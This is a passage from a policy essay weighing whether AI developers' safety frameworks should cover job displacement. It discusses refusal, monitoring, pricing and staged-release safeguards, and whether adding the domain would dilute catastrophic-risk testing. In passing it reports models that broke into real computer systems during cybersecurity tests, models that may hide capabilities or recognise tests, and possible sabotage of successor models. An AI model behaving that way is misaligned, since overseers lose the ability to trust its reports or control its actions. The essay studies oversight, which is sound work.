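The scheme suggests that a jobs threshold could go wrong if it relied only on the capability score, because it would treat Countries A and B alike. A better tracking rule would wait for several signs together, such as a high score, rapid growth in the number of firms that let the model finish the accounts unsupervised, and a fall in vacancies for junior bookkeepers. A developer can supply the score and some of the usage data, but it needs a statistics office to supply the vacancy figures.

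Of the safety evaluations that Google DeepMind (2023) collected, 85.6% tested capability and only 5.3% assessed systemic impact. Systemic risks may look unsuited to testing partly because developers had built most of their methods to test capability.

### What OpenAI did with persuasion

The closest precedent for excluding job loss is the exclusion of persuasion, which also depends on how other people respond. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, included persuasion as a full category and would have rated a model Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. OpenAI had promised not to release anything above "medium" risk, and its recent models had already reached medium on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*.

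In April 2025, OpenAI removed its persuasion category and didn't keep it even as a Research Category. The company said that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the challenges needed societal solutions. It said it would instead ban political campaigning and lobbying with its products, look for influence operations among its users, and support industry standards and state laws on labeling AI content. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was for catastrophic risks and was only one part of the company's safety work.

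Several critics objected to the decision in Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), a Fortune article. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, said it ignored context, because persuasion could be especially dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks from their frameworks just as their models began to approach them. The medium rating is consistent with her worry but doesn't show why OpenAI made the change.

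An outside safety researcher, speaking anonymously to Fortune, defended OpenAI. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than a weapons risk, and that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with it.

The blogger thezvi made the most careful case against the decision. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denied that this excuses the developer. He accepted that a framework can reasonably leave out harms that people can fix once they begin, but objected that a sufficiently persuasive model could talk people out of fixing them.

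Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. OpenAI returned to the subject more tentatively in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks on that list but not yet for manipulation.

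This history partly supports opponents of a jobs domain. OpenAI removed a danger that depends on the public's reactions from its assessments, and when it added the danger back, it still thought monitoring after release would work better than testing beforehand. Job loss is also harder to handle in one respect, because OpenAI can search for political propagandists among its users and ban them, but it can hardly ban customers who want to save labor.

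The precedent is weaker support for leaving job loss out entirely. Google DeepMind's threshold shows that a developer can set one for a harm that happens only if other people act. The need for public action isn't decisive either, because OpenAI and Anthropic both call for public measures as well as model tests to address biological threats. And thezvi's main worry about persuasion, that it might keep people from remedying it, applies less to unemployment, because people who lose their jobs usually notice and can still vote for someone who promises to help.

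In some ways, monitoring after release would also work better for jobs than for misleading chatbot answers, because governments already collect employment data, while nobody counts the people misled. But OpenAI warns in its work on European employment that aggregate statistics will show major changes only after firms and workers have begun to adapt. It suggests linking official data to measures of AI capability and workplace adoption.

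## Could any safeguard reduce displacement without disabling the product?

A developer that could forecast displacement well would still need a way to reduce it. For the dangers already in its framework, OpenAI expects customers to keep most of a model's benefits when safeguards are in place, and it writes in its change log that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". Critics answer that job loss is an exception, because an employer who buys a model to do bookkeeping pays for the same ability that makes the bookkeeper unnecessary.

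The framework lists the kinds of safeguard that OpenAI used against misuse of GPT-6 Astra: refusal, usage monitoring and trust-based access, which limits the strongest capabilities to customers the company believes won't misuse them.

### Two managers with the same request

Maria and Tom each run an office with two bookkeepers. Both ask a model, in identical words, to read supplier invoices, match them to orders and enter them in the accounts. Maria has a backlog of 900 invoices and suppliers waiting to be paid, while Tom plans to dismiss both his bookkeepers at the end of the month.

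Any rule that makes the model refuse Tom's request also makes it refuse Maria's. If Tom mentioned the dismissals and the model refused, he could delete that sentence and ask again, because the model can match an invoice without knowing his reasons. A novice who wants to make a pathogen would find it harder to hide his purpose, because some of the help he needs is unusual in itself.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra responded safely to almost all of the most severe biological requests but wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology questions. If one biology request in 10,000 were dangerous, the model would refuse about 220 harmless requests for each dangerous one it stopped. Even so, nearly 98% of harmless requests would go through, and the dangerous request might have led to thousands of deaths.

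Suppose one manager in five is like Tom. A model that refused all invoice work would turn away only four managers like Maria for each one like Tom, a much better ratio than in biology, but the developer would lose the entire market for automated invoicing. Real attackers disguise their requests, so the biology figures probably overstate how well refusal works. Even so, OpenAI can partly separate out a group of biology requests to refuse, but has no comparable group in bookkeeping.

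A milder safeguard than refusal would give both managers a weaker model. Anthropic already does this for other risks. According to its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send queries flagged by the model's cybersecurity safeguards to an older model, Opus 4.8, and those flagged by its biology safeguards to Opus 5. An older model would do the same work on invoices but make more mistakes. Tom might dismiss one bookkeeper and keep the other to correct the errors. That is close to the "so-so" automation that worries Acemoglu and Restrepo.

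The developer could monitor what each manager does over several months. It might notice that nobody in Tom's office checks the entries any more, but Maria's office might also stop checking once she trusts the model. Dismissals show up in payroll records, which the developer doesn't have. Intentions can also change. Maria might clear her backlog by May and then decide not to replace a bookkeeper who retires in July, and none of her messages to the model would show the change.

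If the developer did learn about a dismissal, it could block Tom's account, the penalty OpenAI's framework suggests for breaking usage rules. Tom might then hire a bookkeeper again or open an account with another company.

Customers also dislike close monitoring. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to check for misuse. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz mentions problems over data retention when explaining the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. Employers would presumably object more strongly to a supplier that reviewed their staffing decisions.

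Monitoring is much more useful for measuring how people use a product than for blocking particular uses. OpenAI's list includes monitoring of aggregate usage patterns, and Anthropic publishes an Economic Index of how people use Claude. A developer could report, for example, that the share of invoice work nobody checks had risen from 10% to 40% in a year, without knowing what Tom was planning.

Trust-based access comes closest to distinguishing between the managers. The developer could sell automated invoicing only to firms that promise not to dismiss bookkeepers for two years, which Maria would agree to and Tom would not. Developers already sell the same model on different terms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards,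 while organizations in those fields can apply for Mythos.

Anthropic's vetting covers security teams and research laboratories. Similar vetting to limit job displacement would have to cover every business that sends invoices, and someone would have to check that each firm kept its promise.

The promise would also protect only the employees of firms that sign it. If automation lets Maria cut her prices, she may win customers from a competitor who then dismisses his own bookkeeper. A new firm with no bookkeepers could sign without giving anything up. This case is realistic, since Dario Amodei's June 2026 essay, published alongside Anthropic's policy proposals, mentions teams of a few people building businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

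### A sales figure that doubles as a warning

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines the technology the company wants to build as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Adding a number would make this phrase a good capability threshold for displacement.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, 21.3% for its Opus 5.5, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

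If Anthropic had set a jobs threshold at 25%, Fable 5.1 would have scored well below it and Fable 5.2 well above it. Anthropic lists Fable 5.2's score on the model's sales page, and it cut the price by a fifth in the same release. Under a jobs threshold, the company would have to treat one of its best selling points as evidence of a hazard.

Anthropic's pitch to investors also links value to labor. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* that the company estimated its potential market at $30 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy. Analysts told her the figure was as much marketing as math. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could reach it without counting a great deal of work that employers now pay people to do.

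Much of what customers value in a model also displaces workers, but not all of it. The Remote Labor Index tests whether an agent can finish a whole project, which matters more to a client who wants to replace a freelancer than to a freelancer who wants help. Opus 5.5 completes only about half as many of these projects as Fable 5.2. Yet the two models score similarly on AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work, where Opus leads 1800 to 1785 on one measure and trails 61.2% to 66.1% on the other. The tests differ in too many ways to prove much, but the results suggest that one model can be about as useful as another on some office tasks while being much worse at doing a job alone.

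### Tools that assist workers

Some economists want developers to make use of that gap. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argues that people who work with AI keep some bargaining power because employers still need them, while people whom AI imitates closely lose it. He thinks engineers, executives and governments all have too much reason to prefer imitation. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson want governments to fund research on tools that extend workers' skills and to stop taxing wages more heavily than equipment and software.

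In Maria's office, a tool of this kind might suggest a match for each invoice, explain any mismatch and leave the decision to the bookkeeper. Developers would have to build it, and employers would have to choose it over full automation.

There is good evidence that AI tools designed to assist workers help the people who use them. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied customer-service agents who received suggested replies from an AI model. The agents resolved 14% more issues an hour on average, and the least experienced resolved 34% more. At that average rate, a company can handle the same number of issues with about 12% fewer hours of work. Whether anyone loses hours depends on whether customers bring the company more issues. An assisting tool can therefore still displace people, though probably more slowly than a model that answers customers itself.

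Amodei allows that lasting job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology", but he writes that Anthropic helps customers find new sources of revenue so that they can do more with their existing staff, and that it looks for ways to keep people active in the work. The company's product page, by contrast, advertises that Fable 5.2 can run engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. Karpf (2026) describes the general problem in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*: "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money."

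A customer who dislikes the approval step can also buy from someone else. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows that Anthropic includes in its comparison, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. If Anthropic made its model less willing to work unsupervised, Tom could move to Google and lose nothing by that measure. He could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The original developer can't monitor a copy running in Tom's office or hold him to a promise about staffing. Open-weight models usually perform worse than the best commercial ones, but one may still be good enough to match invoices.

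OpenAI's framework addresses this problem for the risks it already covers. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival. A developer could invoke such a clause for bookkeeping immediately, because its competitors already sell that capability.

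### Rules for employers

Katya Klinova and Anton Korinek, who wrote the 2023 Brookings commentary, helped develop guidelines at the Partnership on AI, an industry and nonprofit group. The guidelines don't depend on a model refusing anything. They include a Job Impact Assessment for identifying signs that a particular system will help or harm workers, and a set of practices for companies that build or use AI. Those practices include giving workers a real say in how an employer introduces a system and staying neutral when workers try to organize.

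In Tom's office, a union could use the assessment to bargain over what happened to the two bookkeepers before he bought the software. Klinova and Korinek's definition of mitigation includes this, since it ranges from eliminating a risk to ensuring that people who lose out get a remedy or compensation.

They argue for the tools but don't give results from firms that have tried them. They also point out that only 6% of American private-sector workers belong to unions, so most bookkeepers have no one to bargain for them. But if a government required employers to adopt the practices, Tom couldn't avoid them by switching models, even to one he had downloaded, because the duty would fall on his workplace.

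Higher prices would be easier to introduce, but they would work badly. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (words or parts of words) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes. If matching an invoice requires reading 5,000 tokens and writing 1,000, it costs 8 cents. A bookkeeper who earns $30 an hour and handles six invoices an hour costs $5 per invoice. Anthropic would have to raise its price to more than sixty times the current level before the bookkeeper was cheaper. If the model repeatedly checked its work and used twenty times as many tokens, an invoice would cost $1.60, and a price about three times as high would be enough.

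A higher price might also deter a manager who isn't cutting jobs. Suppose faster payment is worth $3 an invoice to Maria, because suppliers stop charging her late fees, while Tom saves $5 an invoice in wages. At a price of $4, Maria stops using the product and her backlog returns, but Tom still dismisses his staff. A price rise eliminates the uses worth least to buyers, which aren't necessarily the ones that displace workers.

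A tax on business use of AI, like the robot taxes discussed earlier, would have the same effect on Maria and Tom as any other price rise. It would at least cover every commercial supplier, so Tom couldn't avoid it by moving from Anthropic to Google. He might still avoid it by running an open-weight model on his own machines, because he would have no subscription to tax.

Governments can distinguish between the two managers more precisely by targeting dismissals. Only Tom would have to pay compulsory severance, one of Beraja and Zorzi's suggestions. Amodei's proposed tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs would reward Maria but not Tom. Neither measure would do much about the bookkeeper whom Maria doesn't replace or the graduate whom no firm hires.

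### Buying time

Developers could also release a model in stages. OpenAI's list of safeguards includes gradual release to wider groups of users, with monitoring for abuse at each step. To monitor effects on jobs, a developer might sell automated invoicing to 200 firms for six months, publish what happened to their staff, and then offer it to everyone. The developer would run the trial, perhaps with a labor ministry collecting the employment figures. The trial would produce better evidence than a test score, although many firms take much longer than six months to reorganize.

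A delay by itself is worth little to a displaced worker. By the earlier calculation from Davis and von Wachter's estimates, she loses $84,000 in good economic times. Postponing the same loss by 90 days reduces its present value by about $1,000 at their 5% discount rate. She gains much more if she uses the time to train for other work, or if a legislature uses it to pass wage insurance. A government that planned to support neither would have little reason to ask for the delay.

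The best-known proposal for a delay would still allow sales to customers. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) listed serious economic disruption among AI's risks, along with loss of control, cyberattack and bioterrorism. It called for slower progress so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed speed limits on AI that improves AI, as one of five principles for legislation. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, but they could sell it to Maria and Tom in the meantime.

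Such a wait could still slow displacement indirectly by delaying each stronger model. If every generation were delayed by the full wait, the fourth model from now would arrive 240 to 360 days later. The real effect would probably be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

Anthropic has already voluntarily adopted a weaker version. The investor and blogger Michael Parekh reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next, and has delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. Competitors need not do the same. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, the company will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will carry out the rest of the plan to slow AI progress only if the whole industry joins.

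A law would stop customers from moving to another American developer, but it wouldn't bind foreign ones. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that requiring government approval for models would create long queues and "handicap the U.S. relative to China", as Fortune (2026) reported. The magazine's writer replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation. That is a fair answer to the claim that safety rules destroy competition, but a weaker one to the point about China, because San Francisco's restaurants don't compete with unregulated ones abroad, whereas Tom can download a foreign open-weight model.

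### What developers do about automated research

So far, the critics are right that a developer has no equivalent of the biological safeguards. But they also assume that a danger belongs in a framework only if such a safeguard exists, and the developers' own rules contradict this.

A capability's value to its developer is not enough to keep it out of a safety framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both track AI that automates AI research, even though that work is useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as making automated research the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

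OpenAI and Anthropic both rely mainly on safeguards other than making the model refuse. When a model reaches High in self-improvement, OpenAI requires security controls, such as strict limits on access to the model and audits by outside firms, but does not require the model to refuse research tasks. At Critical, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that a model can cross by being able to replace the company's research staff. Crossing it calls for better security, logs of all critical AI development work, checks on the model's behavior and published Risk Reports.

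Anthropic may already have tested this arrangement. METR examined private company data and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

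In its prospectus, Anthropic concedes only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically faster progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Four days after METR published its findings, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and three weeks after that Amodei announced the training delay and the 14-day wait. So as Anthropic approached the threshold, it came under outside scrutiny and slowed down modestly, while the model kept doing research.

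The comparison is limited, however, because automated research does its worst damage at a later step, for instance when someone steals the model or the model sabotages its successor. A developer can guard that step without restricting the research. When a model takes over Tom's invoices, the useful work itself takes hours away from the bookkeepers. They lose income later, but a developer has no control over that step.

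But OpenAI's idea of a safeguard already extends beyond the model. Its guidelines for Critical biological capability tell the company to contribute to "improved public policy and pandemic preparedness", and those for High cyber capability call for better defensive policies and tools. Anthropic promises policymakers recommendations on detecting and responding to new biological threats. Similar measures for jobs might look like this:

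| What developers do or plan for other risks | An equivalent for jobs |
|---|---|
| Log all critical AI development work | Record use by occupation, including how much work nobody checks |
| Assess how each model behaves | Test whether each model can do a bookkeeper's whole job |
| Publish Risk Reports with outside review | Publish a jobs report that labor economists review |
| Guard the model against theft | None, because bookkeepers don't lose work through theft |
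| Contribute to pandemic preparedness | Help draft and fund wage insurance and retraining |

Most of these measures are forms of reporting or tracking, and they could be phased in. In its policy, Anthropic considers adding earlier, more easily measured thresholds for automated research that would trigger lighter responses. For jobs, a developer might similarly publish its figures at one threshold and notify the labor ministry at the next. Such notice could be modeled on American law, which generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to announce a mass layoff 60 days ahead. A developer's warning would be less specific, but it could come before any employer had decided to dismiss anyone.

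Developers could also contribute money, though not enough to replace public programs. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. One percent of that would be $672 million, slightly more than Congress budgeted for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2022. It would fully cover losses of $84,000 each for only 8,000 workers.

Confidentiality could weaken a jobs report even if a developer agreed to publish one. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Figures on which industries have stopped checking the model's work would also be commercially sensitive. An outside reviewer with access to the full data could still tell a labor ministry whether the published conclusions were sound,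 as METR did for automated research, but economists without that access would have to trust the reviewer.

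## Would adding it weaken testing for catastrophic risks?

Reviewing a jobs report would take time and staff, and the outside groups that review AI developers have little of either. Critics worried about dilution think a jobs forecast doesn't justify even a small loss of attention to catastrophic risks, because a government can still respond to unemployment that a developer failed to predict.

Dilution could happen in three ways, and each depends on the form that inclusion takes:

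| What could go wrong | Reporting | Tracking | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs take evaluators and testing time from catastrophes | Little, if staff use existing data after release | Some, because each new model needs more tests | Most, because the tests must finish before release |
| Every useful model crosses the threshold, so exceptions become routine | Doesn't arise, because there is no threshold | Warnings become routine and people ignore them | Executives get used to waiving release rules |
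| People lose track of what "safe" means | Only if jobs and catastrophes share one rating | Only if they share one rating | Likely, because a model could fail by being good at accounting |

### Ten business days

METR's September 2026 test of Claude Opus 5.5 shows how little time evaluators can have. METR had access to the model for ten business days, under an unpaid agreement, and used five tasks to test whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research (*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). METR did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developer intends, or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

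METR's access has since improved. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that in October Anthropic began giving a six-person METR team almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors have. A year earlier, METR was seeking funding for all three of its main lines of work (METR, 2025).

If those six people also had to assess effects on jobs, how much their catastrophe testing suffered would depend on how thorough it was to begin with. Suppose 100 person-days of testing give an 80% chance of finding a serious flaw, and each day has the same chance of revealing it if nobody has found it yet. Moving 15 of those days to a jobs assessment raises the chance of missing the flaw from 20% to about 25%. If the 100 days had given a 99% chance, the same move would raise it only from 1% to 2%. Critics therefore have a stronger case if catastrophe testing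 is far from thorough.

### How good is the existing testing?

Testing for catastrophic risks is far from thorough, at least at Anthropic, which publishes more about its reasoning than most developers. In August 2026 the company rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

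The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Anthropic concedes some of the same weaknesses in its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes and might recognize tests more often.

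More staff time would fix some of these problems but not others. A blog post on the same report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that the company uses to pick out dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, but a person with time to check might have. The post also says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models now score too high for the tests to tell them apart. Running those tests for another week would add little, because somebody has to invent better ones.

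Haste caused another failure. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of test sessions, for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR.

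Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and its Claude model reviewed those and found no other case as serious. So haste can make a safety team miss things, as the critics fear. But AI can also do much of the reading, so the amount of testing a team can do is less fixed than one would expect from the number of evaluators.

### An exception for every release

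The second kind of dilution could happen even if a developer had unlimited staff. Suppose a company releases twelve models in a year, and each can do most of a bookkeeper's work. Under gating, each would need a safeguard that prevents displacement but leaves the product useful. Developers have no such safeguard, so the executives must either stop selling models or grant twelve exceptions. If they grant the exceptions and then receive a thirteenth request, for a model with weak biological safeguards, they might approve it more readily because exceptions have become routine.

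A threshold causes trouble when models keep crossing it and the developer has no adequate response. A model crossing a threshold often isn't a problem in itself, as OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra showed.

Anthropic's experience suggests that costly safety requirements can give a company an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Until February 2026, reaching a higher threshold under its policy could require very costly protections or even a pause. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting the policy.

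One of the thresholds that Anthropic's new policy replaced was close to a jobs test. Models crossed it if they could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy kept only a much higher threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and turned a similar requirement into a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund don't claim that Anthropic made this change to avoid declaring that a model had crossed the threshold. Still, a company that had trouble with a threshold based on one junior job would probably have more trouble with thresholds for hundreds of occupations.

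Tracking has a milder version of the problem. If a developer warns the labor ministry about bookkeepers every time it releases a model, officials will soon stop reading the warnings. The developer could avoid this by sending one notice per occupation, when a model can first do most of the work, and another only if the cost or quality changes sharply.

### Why institutions keep the list short

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they keep their frameworks narrow partly to stay focused. OpenAI makes the dilution argument in a footnote, explaining that it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude". But its definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, so this reasoning excludes small harms of any kind but does not exclude very large economic ones.

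Anthropic writes that it wants its policy to concentrate on its main measures against catastrophe "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". It is explaining why it meets some legal obligations in separate documents. Critics of a jobs domain can fairly cite this as evidence that a developer worries about overloading its framework, but Anthropic doesn't discuss whether job loss would distract its testers.

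Separate documents have drawbacks too. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and has no binding rules on models the company uses only internally. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. A separate jobs report would keep the catastrophe policy short, but a company might find the report easier to neglect.

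The UK government made a similar choice for the first international AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In its introduction to the event, the government focused on misuse and loss of control, and pointed to work on other harms at bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. It added that it did not mean to minimize wider risks to society.

The UK government's background paper for the summit treated labor market disruption as a risk, giving it a section alongside those on misinformation and bias. But work was not on the formal agenda, as the Institute for the Future of Work's *AI as Co-Pilot* (2023) pointed out.

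Unions objected to both the summit's agenda and its guest list. The TUC, Britain's main federation of unions, helped coordinate an open letter from more than 100 organizations. The letter called the summit a missed opportunity and said it had marginalized the workers most affected by AI. UNI Global Union, an international federation that signed, quoted the letter's criticism of a closed event "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. The organizers had limited attendance to about 100 people, according to Verdict. These groups believed catastrophic risks were already taking scarce attention away from workers.

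The UK government later reported that, despite the narrow agenda, participants had substantive discussions about AI's wider effects on society, including suggestions that these might be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. Participants still singled out misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing.

The UK government first described the institute that grew out of this work in broad terms, then narrowed its focus. In the institute's founding paper, the government wrote that AI could change labor markets and the economy faster than any earlier technology. In February 2025, it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattack and crime, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government didn't explicitly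 rule out employment, but a focus on security leaves little obvious place for it.

These decisions show that developers and governments take the dilution argument seriously, but not that a longer list would have made anyone worse at testing for weapons.

### When a short list makes the rest optional

A short list makes it clear what a developer must do, but it can also imply that nothing else matters much. That concern was central to a dispute in Europe over the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

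*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) traces the argument through four drafts. The first listed six systemic risks. The second split the list into a main group, which included nuclear risks and loss of oversight, and "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to fundamental rights, infrastructure and public security. Critics replied that the AI Act had no such ranking and that this one made large-scale discrimination look like an optional concern. The third draft weakened the second group's label further, to risks "for potential consideration".

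In March 2025, eight of the people who had negotiated the AI Act, including the Italian parliamentarian Brando Benifei, wrote to the European Commission to protest that the drafters of the code of practice had made it voluntary for developers to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They said the negotiators had never intended this, and argued that a code of practice had no authority to narrow a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed.

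The final version, published in July 2025, dropped the two tiers but still names four compulsory risks. Torchio and Goodger welcomed the end of the tiers, but they also recognize that too broad a definition could burden developers of low-risk models.

The dispute was about rights, not jobs, but it shows a weakness in the compromise of assessing jobs more lightly. If a developer makes release depend on weapons tests but only reports on employment, its staff may treat the jobs report as optional when a release is late. A company could guard against this by requiring the report on a fixed date, even though no release depends on it.

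Rating economic disruption separately would help keep the meaning of "safe" clear. Anthropic already rates its catastrophic risks separately, so readers can see that it considers the risk from misaligned models low, whatever its view of biological weapons. It could also give job loss its own section and measure. With a single grade, a model that can close a firm's accounts and a model that can guide a novice through making a virus could both "fail", and the public couldn't tell which to worry about.

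Anthropic's reports contain one overall judgment, on whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Much of a frontier model's benefit is economic. If a developer counts a firm's savings on bookkeeping as a benefit, it should presumably subtract the bookkeeper's losses. Some assessment of jobs therefore arguably belongs in that judgment, even if job loss never becomes a risk domain.

### Economists and virologists

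The simplest reply to the staffing worry is that different people would do the work. Virologists who write questions about failed laboratory experiments would not be the ones studying payroll records, and labor economists could not replace them. Anthropic already has a separate research program on societal impacts. The number of evaluators also depends on budgets, and Torchio and Goodger urge the EU's AI Office to hire more technical experts, citing the British institute's 250 employees as an example.

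But specialists share some resources that a bigger budget can't easily expand. Someone has to get the best performance out of each new model before any test means much. The same few executives read all the findings, and every test that must finish before release competes for the same days. Economists could avoid most of this competition under reporting, by working after release, but not under gating.

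Some measurements of economic disruption would also help test for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers any field in which very fast progress could threaten international security, and its examples are AI, energy, robotics and weapons development. For now the company tests only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. Measuring how much of a robotics engineer's work a model could do would produce a labor statistic and fill a gap in the company's testing for catastrophic risks, though the same measurement for a bookkeeper would help that testing much less.

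Economists might also improve the existing tests. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied on a survey of model use inside the company to argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report, criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low, but other evidence persuaded it to agree. People who run labor surveys routinely deal with sampling problems and missing answers.

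A broader remit might also attract money and public support. The organizations that protested against Bletchley would have more reason to defend a testing program that covered economic risks to their members, and a labor ministry might pay for part of it. These benefits are plausible but speculative. New money may be reserved for employment research, which would not help the weapons team. The new supporters would also make their own demands, which could expose the process to pressure from interest groups.

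### Measuring dilution

No one appears to have directly measured whether adding a domain weakens testing in the others. The short testing periods and missed incidents show that evaluators are stretched, but none of those failures happened because someone was assessing effects on jobs.

Developers' records could show whether adding a domain weakens other testing, since companies have already changed their lists of assessed risks. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation that September. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks in February 2026 without explaining why. A researcher could compare how many hours each company spent on biological tests per model before and after the change, and how many flaws outsiders later found. If domains draw on the same limited staff, those hours should have risen at OpenAI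 and fallen at Google DeepMind, compared with companies whose lists stayed the same.

The comparison would be rough because there are so few cases and the companies were also hiring and releasing stronger models at the time. They don't publish their staff hours, so an outside team with internal access, like METR's at Anthropic, would be best placed to collect the figures.

An experiment would give a cleaner result. Researchers could plant known flaws in test models, such as a disabled biology filter, and give evaluation teams ten days to find them. Some teams, chosen at random, would also have to complete a jobs assessment in that time, while the others would look only for catastrophic risks. To reliably detect a fall in the share of flaws found from 80% to 70%, each group would need about 290 chances to find a flaw. Thirty teams per group, each looking for ten flaws, would roughly supply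 that, but more would be needed if a team that misses one flaw is more likely to miss others. A third group should do the jobs assessment with an economist and extra time. If teams doing the jobs assessment found fewer flaws only when they lacked this help, the remedy would be to fund the assessment separately.

It would be much easier to test how adding economic disruption affects what people take "safe" to mean. Researchers could show several hundred people summaries of the same two models, giving some people a single grade for each model and others separate ratings for weapons and jobs. They could then ask everyone which model would be more useful to someone trying to make a pathogen.

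## Would it open safety assessment to political capture?

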